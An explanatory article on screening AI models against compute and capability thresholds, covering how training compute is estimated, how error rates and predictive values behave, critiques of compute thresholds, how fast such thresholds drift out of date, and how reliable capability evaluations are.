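# Universal, random and targeted screening for AI systems above a compute or capability threshold

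## What does it mean to screen AI systems against a threshold?

Screening means searching a population for members that meet some condition, usually so that they can be examined more closely. Doctors screen for disease, and tax authorities screen for returns worth auditing. In AI governance, the population is AI models, the companies that develop them, or the computers that train or run them, and the condition is being above a threshold set in a law or policy. Governments have so far defined most of these thresholds in terms of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train. An authority that applies such a rule has to find out who is above the threshold. It can check everyone, a random sample, or those that some sign suggests are above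 it, and these approaches differ in the mistakes they lead to and in how much they cost.

### Why rules draw a line

Duties take money and attention to comply with and to enforce. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds as the standard way of keeping duties in proportion to risk. It defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anything that exceeds a fixed value on some quantity of interest gets more scrutiny. Among its examples from other fields, US labour law spares small businesses by exempting those with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties. US banking law applies heightened scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets, so that supervisors can concentrate on a few institutions.

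A numerical threshold also makes the scope of a rule clearer. The law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that many policy proposals refer broadly to "advanced systems" or "systems with dangerous capabilities". A developer can hardly tell from such a phrase whether the rule applies to it.

A threshold is somewhat arbitrary when the risk varies continuously, as most risks do. A model just under the line and a model just over it receive different treatment even if they behave alike. Lawmakers must also pick something they can measure, which is rarely the thing they are worried about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* groups the possible measures into properties of the developer (such as headcount), resources used in development (such as training compute), properties of the model (such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities)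 and impact (such as the number of users). A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test the model only once it exists and count its users only after release.

This timing is much of the case for compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that more training compute goes with lower prediction error, which goes with greater capability, which in turn goes with greater risk. These correlations are all imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They still defend it as an initial filter because it is easy to calculate, known early and open to outside verification, and they would attach only fairly light duties to it, such as notifying the regulator and evaluating the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes a similar but more tentative position, that if regulators use compute thresholds at all,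 an initial filter may be their best function. *Beyond Training* (2026) also accepts compute as a "pre-screen", but notes that every regime it reviews attaches duties to training and none to inference, the running of a finished model, where developers can now gain a good deal of capability.

### Four things to screen

The most common object of screening is the model, but models are hard to count. Developers and their customers repeatedly fine-tune a model, that is, train it a little further on specialized data, and counting each variant as a new model would greatly increase the number to screen. For this reason, Heim and Koessler advise against measuring each variant again.

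A rule can instead screen the developer, for instance by revenue or number of employees. Company size is easy to look up, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions against relying on it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed that a small organisation can produce a very influential model, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may count as small by headcount. A size threshold could miss these developers but cover large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

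The third object is the computing cluster, a large group of chips wired together to work on one task. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. The fourth is the customer who rents computing power from a cloud provider. A know-your-customer (KYC) check requires the provider to establish who the customer is, much as a bank must identify its account holders. According to the same paper, this part of the US order relied on the assumption that cloud providers can recognise and report relevant training activity.

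Cluster lines and model lines are easy to confuse, but a cluster line is set in operations per second and a model line in total operations. A cluster exactly at the former US line, running at its full theoretical speed, would need a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs achieve perhaps 20% to 60% of theoretical speed, so 19 to 58 days is more realistic. A large cluster is therefore evidence that its owner could train a model above the line, but not proof that anyone has, since the same chips can be used to answer users' questions.

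### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of operations that a developer uses to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. Regulators and researchers disagree about where training ends. The EU counts cumulatively, including fine-tuning and the generation of some artificial training data. Heim and Koessler (2024) would count only pre-training, the long first run on a broad mass of data, on the grounds that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and rarely more than 14%. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote that the boundary between pre-training and later stages had begun to blur.

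For language models the usual estimate is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

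Estimating the training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from 2026, requires some care because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on any given token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical paper, reports 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters, since the idle ones perform no operations. DeepSeek puts the training data at more than 32 trillion tokens. The estimate is then 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion, or about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, more than thirty times too high.

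A second method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission accepts either method and works through both in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain who falls under the AI Act's duties for such models. In one example, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours, which at 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

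For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the short formula's estimate (3.8 × 10^25 operations) with that of a detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts (4.06 × 10^25), and find a gap of about 6%. The parameter method and the hardware method also tend to agree to within a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. Neither method gives the exact number of operations, but this hardly matters for most models, because they lie far from any threshold. For a model close to a threshold, the error can determine whether it is classed as above or below.

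### The strategy and the test

Universal screening checks every member of a defined population, or obliges every member to declare itself. A duty on all developers that sell in the EU, for example, is universal within that group but does not reach anyone outside it. Random screening selects cases by chance, with known probabilities, so that every member might be chosen and none can know in advance. Targeted screening selects cases because of some sign that they may be above the threshold, such as an unusually large order of chips or a tip from an employee. Two-stage screening uses a simple filter to decide who gets a more demanding second test. Heim and Koessler propose a two-stage arrangement, with compute as the filter and capability evaluations for whatever it selects.

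All of these are ways to decide whom to check. How to judge a case is a separate question, and discussions of AI thresholds often confuse the two. *The Headphone and Loudspeaker Test–Part II*, a paper about checking over the internet whether participants in hearing experiments are wearing headphones, distinguishes a screening *test* from a screening *strategy*. A test is a procedure with a sensitivity and specificity that one can report, and a strategy is how someone starts the test and decides where to apply it. For AI models, the test might be the six-times formula, an inspection of a cluster's logs, or an evaluation of what the model can do. An authority can combine any of these tests with any strategy.

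It is useful to separate choosing which models to check from testing them, because either can fail without the other. An inspector who draws one model in ten at random and judges each one perfectly will still miss about nine out of ten of the models she is looking for. An authority that checks every model with a poor test will reach all the models it is looking for but misjudge many of them. In targeted screening, the sign used to pick cases is itself a sort of test, with its own misses and false alarms, though nobody may ever have measured them.

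### Four outcomes and an invented case

A test either flags a case or does not, and the case either is a true target or is not. That makes four outcomes. A flagged target is a true positive, and a flagged non-target is a false positive. A target that the test leaves unflagged is a false negative, and an unflagged non-target is a true negative. Four proportions describe how the outcomes fall:

- Sensitivity is the share of true targets that the test flags.
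- Specificity is the share of non-targets that it leaves unflagged.
- The base rate, which medical writers call prevalence, is the share of true targets in the population.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true targets.

This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Developers release 1,000 models in a year, and 20 of them are truly above the threshold, a base rate of 2%. Under universal screening, an authority checks all 1,000 with a test that has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

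| | Truly above the line | Truly below the line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 (true positives) | 49 (false positives) | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives) | 931 (true negatives) | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The test finds 18 of the 20 and misses 2. It also flags 5% of the 980 models below the line, which is 49. Of the 67 flags only 18 are right, or 27%. Most people find this surprisingly low for a test that sounds 90% or 95% accurate. The general formula, which *Optimization of Case Definitions for Sensitivity as a Preventive Strategy* gives for infections, shows where the number comes from:

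positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With the invented figures, this is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), or 27%. The predictive value is low because non-targets outnumber targets by 49 to 1, so even a 5% false-alarm rate produces more false flags than true ones. Raising the sensitivity to 1.00 would lift the predictive value only to 29%, whereas raising the specificity from 0.95 to 0.99 would lift it to 65%. The base rate matters as much. If 200 of the 1,000 models were above the line, 82% of the original test's flags would be correct.

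Medical statisticians generally regard sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, while predictive values change with the population, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains. That stability is a little doubtful for compute thresholds, because the effect of an estimation error depends on how close a model is to the threshold. An estimate that is off by 30% won't misclassify a model at a hundredth of the threshold, but it can easily misclassify one at nine-tenths of it. If developers come to cluster just below a threshold, the same estimation method will misclassify more models.

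Whether 27% is acceptable depends on what happens after a system is flagged. Sending 49 unnecessary letters asking for documents is a modest burden for 18 finds, but 49 unnecessary evaluations lasting months would be too much. The obvious remedy is a second test. *Disease Prevalence Matters*, a paper on coronavirus testing, reports that where 1% of people had the infection, a positive result from a rapid antigen test alone was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 96.1% when a molecular test confirmed it. But requiring two positive results also means missing more infections, which the predictive value doesn't reflect. With sensitivities of 69.2% for the antigen test and 88.1% for the molecular one, and independent errors, the two tests together would find only about 61% of infections.

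Real base rates for AI models are uncertain. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. These are running totals, whereas the invented case counts a single year, but they suggest that a few dozen new targets a year is a reasonable order of magnitude. However, Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their confidence intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models across those dates. An authority planning its staffing from those numbers would not know whether it needed a small team or a large department.

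### Measurement error and proxy error

We have not yet examined what "truly above the line" means. A verdict about an AI model can be wrong in two quite different ways, and each needs a different remedy.

Measurement error is a wrong value for the quantity in the rule. DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how it can arise without bad faith. The estimate above, 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, puts the model about 6% below the EU's 10^25 line. But the European Commission allows providers a margin of 30% either way, and 30% around that estimate runs from 6.6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, which includes the line. The company also gives the token count only as "more than 32T", and 35 trillion would be enough to put the model over. The estimate excludes all compute used after pre-training, some of which the EU counts. An outsider cannot tell from the published figures alone which side of the line the model falls on, though better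 records would settle the question.

With a proxy error, the measurement is correct, but the quantity measured fails to track what the rule is meant to catch. For example, the European Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as an indication that a model which generates language or images is "general-purpose", meaning that it can perform a wide range of tasks competently. The guidelines include the hypothetical case of a model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP. The model produces text and used ten times the threshold amount of compute, so it meets the criterion. But if it can only transcribe, it is not general-purpose and is out of scope under the guidelines. Auditing the developer's chips would not correct this error, because the compute figure is already accurate. The guidelines also allow for the opposite case, in which a model below the threshold is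 general-purpose.

An error rate therefore has meaning only once someone has defined what the screen is supposed to detect. The transcription model is a true positive if the target is "more than 10^23 FLOP and able to generate text", and a false positive if the target is "general-purpose". The same problem arises in medicine, where researchers judge a screening test by comparing it with a more authoritative test, which they used to call the gold standard. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* uses the term "reference standard" instead, because the authoritative tests have themselves turned out to be open to doubt. For training compute, a full audit of the training logs would be a tolerable reference standard, at least in principle. For dangerous capability, the best candidate is a thorough evaluation of the model, which can also be wrong.

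Sensitivity and specificity can change a great deal depending on which property the screening is judged against. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an auditor measures training compute without error and flags exactly the 20 models above the compute threshold. Judged against compute, her sensitivity and specificity are both 1.00. Suppose also that 12 of those 20 models could give real help with a cyberattack, as could 6 models below the threshold. Judged against that capability, she finds 12 of 18 targets, a sensitivity of 0.67, and 8 of her 20 flags are false positives.

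## How many models does a compute threshold miss or wrongly catch?

The share of dangerous models that a compute threshold catches depends on how closely models' training compute tracks their capabilities. The two are related, but only loosely, and the relationship shifts every year as developers learn to get more out of the same compute. Nobody has measured the resulting error rates, largely because the developers of most leading models keep their training compute secret. The evidence does allow rough estimates of how fast a threshold goes out of date, and forecasts of how many models will exceed it.

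### The case for compute as a first filter

The case starts with scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have observed across many training runs. As developers use more compute to train a model, its error in predicting the next piece of text falls along a fairly smooth curve. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which the larger runs have clearly lower error.

Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations from compute to risk, which starts with the link between compute and error. Compute is known early, and a cloud provider can verify the total without seeing the model's design or its data. It is also hard to game, since a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. Cost rises with compute, so a high threshold spares most universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing cost in 2024 was about $7 million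 for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run.

Compute predicts performance least reliably on individual tasks, which is where a regulator most needs the prediction. Heim and Koessler cite tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, and abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single one. For example, a model could be as good on average as its compute suggests and still be unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, which is what a regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know.

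A narrower argument for compute thresholds is that new dangers should appear first in the largest models. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article on the news site Transformer, acknowledges that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, but points out that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. If the argument is right, a compute threshold can show a regulator where a dangerous ability is likely to appear first, but it is a much poorer guide to who has that ability two years later.

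### Hooker's objections and the replies

Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, wrote the best-known critique of compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She asks whether bigger is always better, and whether a model's risk changes at some particular amount of compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her conclusion that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

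Heim and Koessler reply that the essay lacks nuance about what a threshold is for and describes existing regulations inaccurately. They agree with her that compute is a poor measure of risk, but disagree about whether it is good enough to decide who gets a closer look. Erben and colleagues answer five of her objections. Heim co-wrote both replies, so they are not independent.

Hooker first objects that the relationship between compute and capability is becoming less predictable, with small models often outperforming large ones. Erben and colleagues accept that better algorithms will let smaller models match larger ones, but say the threshold doesn't have to cover them because the AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model based on its capabilities or impact. The Act does give the Commission this power, but someone still has to notice the small model, and the threshold doesn't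 help with that.

She also complains that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues would set the threshold to cover roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This rationale is mainly administrative, because it is based on how many models a regulator can examine properly. A model just below the threshold may be no safer than one just above it.

The reply is stronger on measurement. Hooker points out that policies don't explain how to count operations for newer architectures or for quantisation, which means doing arithmetic with less precise numbers. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate and use their geometric mean. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is tolerable when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. This approach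 addresses measurement error, but even perfect counting would leave the error that comes from using compute as a proxy.

Her fourth objection is that training compute leaves out data quality and optimisation techniques, which often drive capability. Erben and colleagues reply that regulators should allow for these when they adjust the threshold. This fits poorly with their recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because if better data lets developers reach a given capability with less compute, the threshold should come down. They can hold both positions because they have given up on catching every model with a given capability and aim to catch only the current leaders.

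The last objection, that a fixed number soon becomes obsolete, is less disputed. Erben and colleagues favour continuous assessment by an expert body. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on Hooker's essay, also calls for dynamic thresholds and complementary ways of choosing models for scrutiny.

### How capable models end up below the line

Algorithmic progress is the broadest source of false negatives, because better architectures and training methods let everyone reach a given capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler distinguish it from circumvention, since a developer who adopts a better method is not trying to evade the threshold. The distinction matters for assigning blame, but the threshold misses the model in both cases.

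Distillation is a more direct way for a capable model to stay below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small student model on the outputs of a large teacher model, and the student can come close to the teacher's ability with far less compute of its own. It is hard to say how much of the teacher's compute should count towards the student's total. Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on that model's current state. The compute used to generate earlier text that anyone could reuse to train other models would not count. This keeps the accounting manageable but leaves out some of the compute behind the student's ability.

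Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after the long first training run, such as fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these techniques can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At the top of that range, a model pre-trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold, would perform like one pre-trained with 4 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute.

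That is a single benchmark, and small models seem to be less flexible than large ones across different kinds of problem. Heim and Koessler also argue that post-training improves large models as well as small ones, so a small model will seldom overtake one pre-trained with a hundred times more compute. They suggest a regulator could set its threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. This would catch more of the dangerous models, but also many more harmless ones.

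Post-training is taking up a larger share of compute. DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, which Erben and colleagues say they would not have expected a year earlier. They warn that if companies stop training new base models and instead keep improving old ones with little compute, thresholds would no longer work as a preventive tool. As of 2025, they saw no sign of this.

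Compute can also be used after training, by letting a model reason at length before it answers or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as models above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach". The paper adds that the gains tend to level off and that pushing past a plateau takes substantial research, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. However, it also shows a case in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

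Counting the compute used to run a model toward the threshold would be difficult, because the same model would be above the line for one user and below it for another. Erben and colleagues exclude this compute from a threshold aimed at developers because it is used by customers. That is reasonable for deciding who owes which duty, but a threshold meant to catch dangerous capability would still miss a model that becomes dangerous only when someone runs it at length.

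A compute threshold can also miss specialised models. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools built for particular biological tasks, such as predicting protein structures, generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to catch them would also catch a huge number of ordinary language models.

### How fast the threshold drifts

Suppose the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor g every year. After t years:

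compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

A capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start would then take the following amounts.

| Yearly factor g | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 |
| 50 | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 | 8 × 10^19 |

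If lawmakers set a threshold that exactly matches a capability, two years later it will be nine times too high at g = 3 and a hundred times too high at g = 10.

The most useful recent attempt to estimate g comes from researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, and Google DeepMind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. On this scale the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

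capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, each of which used one recipe throughout, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), which is about 6. Their central estimate of g is therefore 6.

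By the same figures, using ten times the compute raises a model's score by about 0.39, and better recipes raise it by the same amount in roughly sixteen months. So a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute would be about as capable as a model trained at the threshold sixteen months earlier.

Ho and colleagues call these estimates highly uncertain and give a range for g of 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty lies in k. Using only the first Llama generation gives a g of about 5, and the second gives 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and they say they cannot explain why. They also had to assume that progress is equally fast at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. A g of 50 can hardly have lasted long, because a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start would take about 8 × 10^19 after three years, which a single A100, a chip from 2020, could perform in three days at full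 speed. A g of 1 would mean that nobody had learned to train models more efficiently. The calculation also leaves out distilled models, so the estimate does not cover every way a capable model can fall below a threshold.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, used about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, just under the 10^25 FLOP threshold the EU agreed in 2023. If g has been 3 over those three years, that compute is equivalent to 27 times as much in 2023 terms, or about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 25 times the threshold.

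Drift also changes who can reach a given capability. At g = 3, a capability that cost $7 million would cost about $780,000 two years later even if chips had not become cheaper. Erben and colleagues estimate that the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, which would reduce the cost further, to about $430,000. A regulator who lowers the threshold to keep up will therefore capture a much larger and less wealthy group of developers. Heim and Koessler accept that this is a reason to raise the threshold as well as a reason to lower it, and they leave the choice to the regulator.

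### What a fixed threshold catches by mistake

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but outsiders can estimate it from the hardware. According to Erben and colleagues, the company reportedly used about 25,000 A100 chips, and the run is thought to have lasted around 100 days. At 312 trillion operations a second per chip and 20% to 60% of full speed, that comes to between 1.3 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, once the leading model but now an old one, is therefore above the EU's threshold at any plausible level of efficiency. Erben and colleagues think models of previous generations probably pose no systemic risk, and they give this as a main reason for raising the threshold.

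Whether such a model is a false positive depends on the target. The AI Act targets capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and GPT-4 no longer has them. If the target were a fixed ability, such as enough skill in chemistry to help a poisoner, a model that had it in 2023 would still have it. The model would stop being a concern only if society's defences had improved. Heim and Koessler point out that this can happen, but the arrival of better models does not mean that it has.

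Other models exceed a threshold without ever having been very capable. A developer may have used its compute badly. Developers also merge models they trained separately, and Erben and colleagues note that the merged models' compute could be added together even though their capabilities do not add up. Large models that generate only images or video may also exceed the threshold, despite having little ability in the domains that concern regulators.

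Even if a compute threshold misses dangerous models as often as it wrongly catches harmless ones, the misses will probably last longer. A company whose harmless model is above the EU's threshold can argue to the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk, and has a strong incentive to do so because success would relieve it of costly duties, whereas a company with a dangerous model below the threshold has no similar incentive to come forward.

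### An attempt at a count

In principle, anyone could measure these errors by sorting known models into a two-by-two table by compute and capability, with the dividing lines set at, for example, 10^25 FLOP and the original GPT-4's score. Ho and colleagues give scores for 17 well-known models and versions as of late 2025, but their developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) have not published total training compute for any of them.

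The estimate above puts GPT-4 over the compute line. Grok 4 is very probably over it too, because Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts Grok 4's predecessor, Grok-3, above 10^26. The other 15 are excluded.

| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Below 10^25 FLOP | Compute undisclosed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's score or higher | 2 | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| Lower score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

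The threshold's sensitivity for the top row would be 100% if all 14 undisclosed models were above the line, and 13% if all 14 were below it. The true figure must be closer to 100%, since several of the 14 were the flagship models of very rich companies. But a compute threshold might miss models like GPT-4o-mini, which is also in the row. OpenAI sold it as a small, cheap model, yet it scores 1.66, slightly higher than GPT-4. The table is almost no help in estimating specificity, because the bottom row has only one model.

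Outside estimates of compute could fill some of the gaps. Researchers sometimes infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores, but those estimates can't be used here because they depend on the relationship between compute and scores that the table is meant to test.

A larger sample would have the same problem. Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models, which are those that set records, attract many users or citations, or cost a great deal to train. For 2023 it lists 70 such models built on a new training run, but has compute figures for only 44 of them. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, of which 156 were notable and only 84 were notable with a specific compute estimate. Small models have the fewest records, so a count based on this database would probably understate how many surprisingly capable ones a threshold misses.

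### A fixed line or one that follows the largest models

It is easier to forecast how many models will exceed a compute threshold than to say how many of them should. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Kumar and Manning, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and 2 were above 10^26. Kumar and Manning projected global training compute and divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. They expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, both with 90% confidence.

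Epoch AI made a separate projection a month later, though from much the same data. It expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with about 60 in its cautious scenario and more than 500 in its aggressive one. In both forecasts, the number of new models grows each year, so a regulator with a fixed threshold would have more to examine every year.

These figures are not counts of models under legal duties. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's rules would not reach a model available only in China, for example, so their figure overstates the number of models the rules cover. It may also leave some out, because companies that modify someone else's model could come under the rules too, and the database omits many models well below the leaders.

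The alternative is a threshold that moves with the largest models. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. By comparison, there were 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, an average increase of about 37 a year. A moving threshold also fits Erben and colleagues' proposal to concentrate on the top 10 to 20 models.

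A moving threshold also has drawbacks, several of which Erben and colleagues acknowledge. Developers cannot easily plan around it, because a rival's training run can change their obligations. A laboratory might time or exaggerate its announcements to shift the threshold. A single run ten times larger than any before would raise the threshold tenfold and exempt most of the models that had been above it, though none of them had become safer. Tying the threshold to the general trend in training compute would soften these effects, but it would still require knowing how large the leading runs are, which the leading companies mostly do not disclose.

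False negatives are the more serious problem. Suppose that a fixed line and a moving line both start at 10^25. The compute of the largest runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so after two years the moving line would be between 1.6 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^26. At g = 3, the capability that took 10^25 at the start would by then take only 1.1 × 10^24. A developer could therefore reach it with about 150 to 220 times less compute than the moving line, compared with nine times less than the fixed line.

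A regulator therefore has to decide what it is looking for before choosing between the two lines. If it wants early warning of abilities that no model has had before, the moving line is better, because it keeps the caseload small and focuses effort where such abilities should appear first. If it wants to find every model that could help someone carry out a particular kind of attack, neither line will work for long, and the moving one will fail sooner. Erben and colleagues accept this. They expect abilities to spread from the largest models to cheaper ones, and would respond mainly with other regulatory measures, lowering the threshold only as a last resort. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* goes further, advising lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric itself as well as updating its value.

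## How reliably do capability tests place a model above or below a line?

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, so it avoids much of the error that comes from using training compute as a proxy for capability. Compute can still serve as a filter for choosing which models to test. But evaluations can also be wrong, because evaluators have to choose the tasks, prompts and pass mark, and poor choices often make a model look weaker than it is.

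### From a threat to a yes or no

Testers start from a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and how an AI system would help them. OpenAI has one for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which models need stronger safeguards. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model reaches the framework's "Critical" level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a broad goal.

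Testers can't let a model attack real hospitals or power stations, so they choose tasks that stand in for the threat, such as breaking into a practice network. They then try to bring out the model's full ability with prompts, tools and tuning, which researchers call elicitation. Finally, they combine the results into a score and compare it with a cut-off.

The tasks in a capability test can be a poor proxy for the capabilities of concern, much as compute can be. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) describes a gap between what common benchmarks measure and what the EU's rules cover, which includes helping with cyberattacks and automating AI research. Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and advise setting thresholds with a margin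 of safety.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) spells out the later steps in enough detail for anyone to follow. It presents a test for "high-impact capabilities", the AI Act's term for what the most advanced models can do. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, released the paper in October 2025 as one of six outside studies to help with applying the Act.

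Their example uses four public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (exam questions with ten options each), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH, and HumanEval (programming problems). They recommend that the regulator standardize the prompting. The model would reason step by step, see no solved examples, and take most of the tests three times.

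The benchmark weights come from a principal component analysis of scores for 33 models. This statistical method finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most, and that sum accounted for 69% of the variation. A model's score is 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25, with each benchmark result written as a fraction between 0 and 1.

The illustrative cut-off was the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 0.99. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.94, just below the cut-off. Another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have put it above.

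Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how stable the ranking was by adding random noise to every benchmark result. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which they consider large, only about 4% of model pairs switched order. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. That is reasonable for the ranking as a whole, but a yes-or-no rule is less reliable for the few models near the cut-off, because noise is most likely to move them across it.

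### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

A model passes one of these tests by doing the dangerous task. If it breaks into the practice network without cheating, it has the ability to do so, at least under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool or stopped the run too early. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability.

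Passing a capability test can be much stronger evidence than failing it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being above the line before testing, and the test has a sensitivity of 0.60, because elicitation is difficult, and a specificity of 0.98. A pass raises the probability that the model is above the line to 97%, while a fail lowers it only to 29%.

Hobbhahn and colleagues' own trial shows how badly elicitation can fail. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further. V3 came fifth of the 33 models with a score of 1.83, but R1 came third from last with −2.66 because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that their elicitation of R1 was broken and present the trial only as a proof of concept.

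The same fault could cause screening to miss a capable model. To save money, they suggest running MMLU-Pro first and testing no further if a model scores below 65%. R1 scored 49.9%, so testing would have stopped there, almost certainly with a false negative. Guessing among the test's ten options would earn about 10%. R1's score is well above that, so an authority that received only the score could easily take it for the result of a mediocre model. Some broken tests are easier to spot. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored 2.7%, well below the guessing rate.

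Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the authority's result should count if the authority, using the same methods as the developer, gets substantially better performance. The rule is sensible, but it works only if the authority repeats the test.

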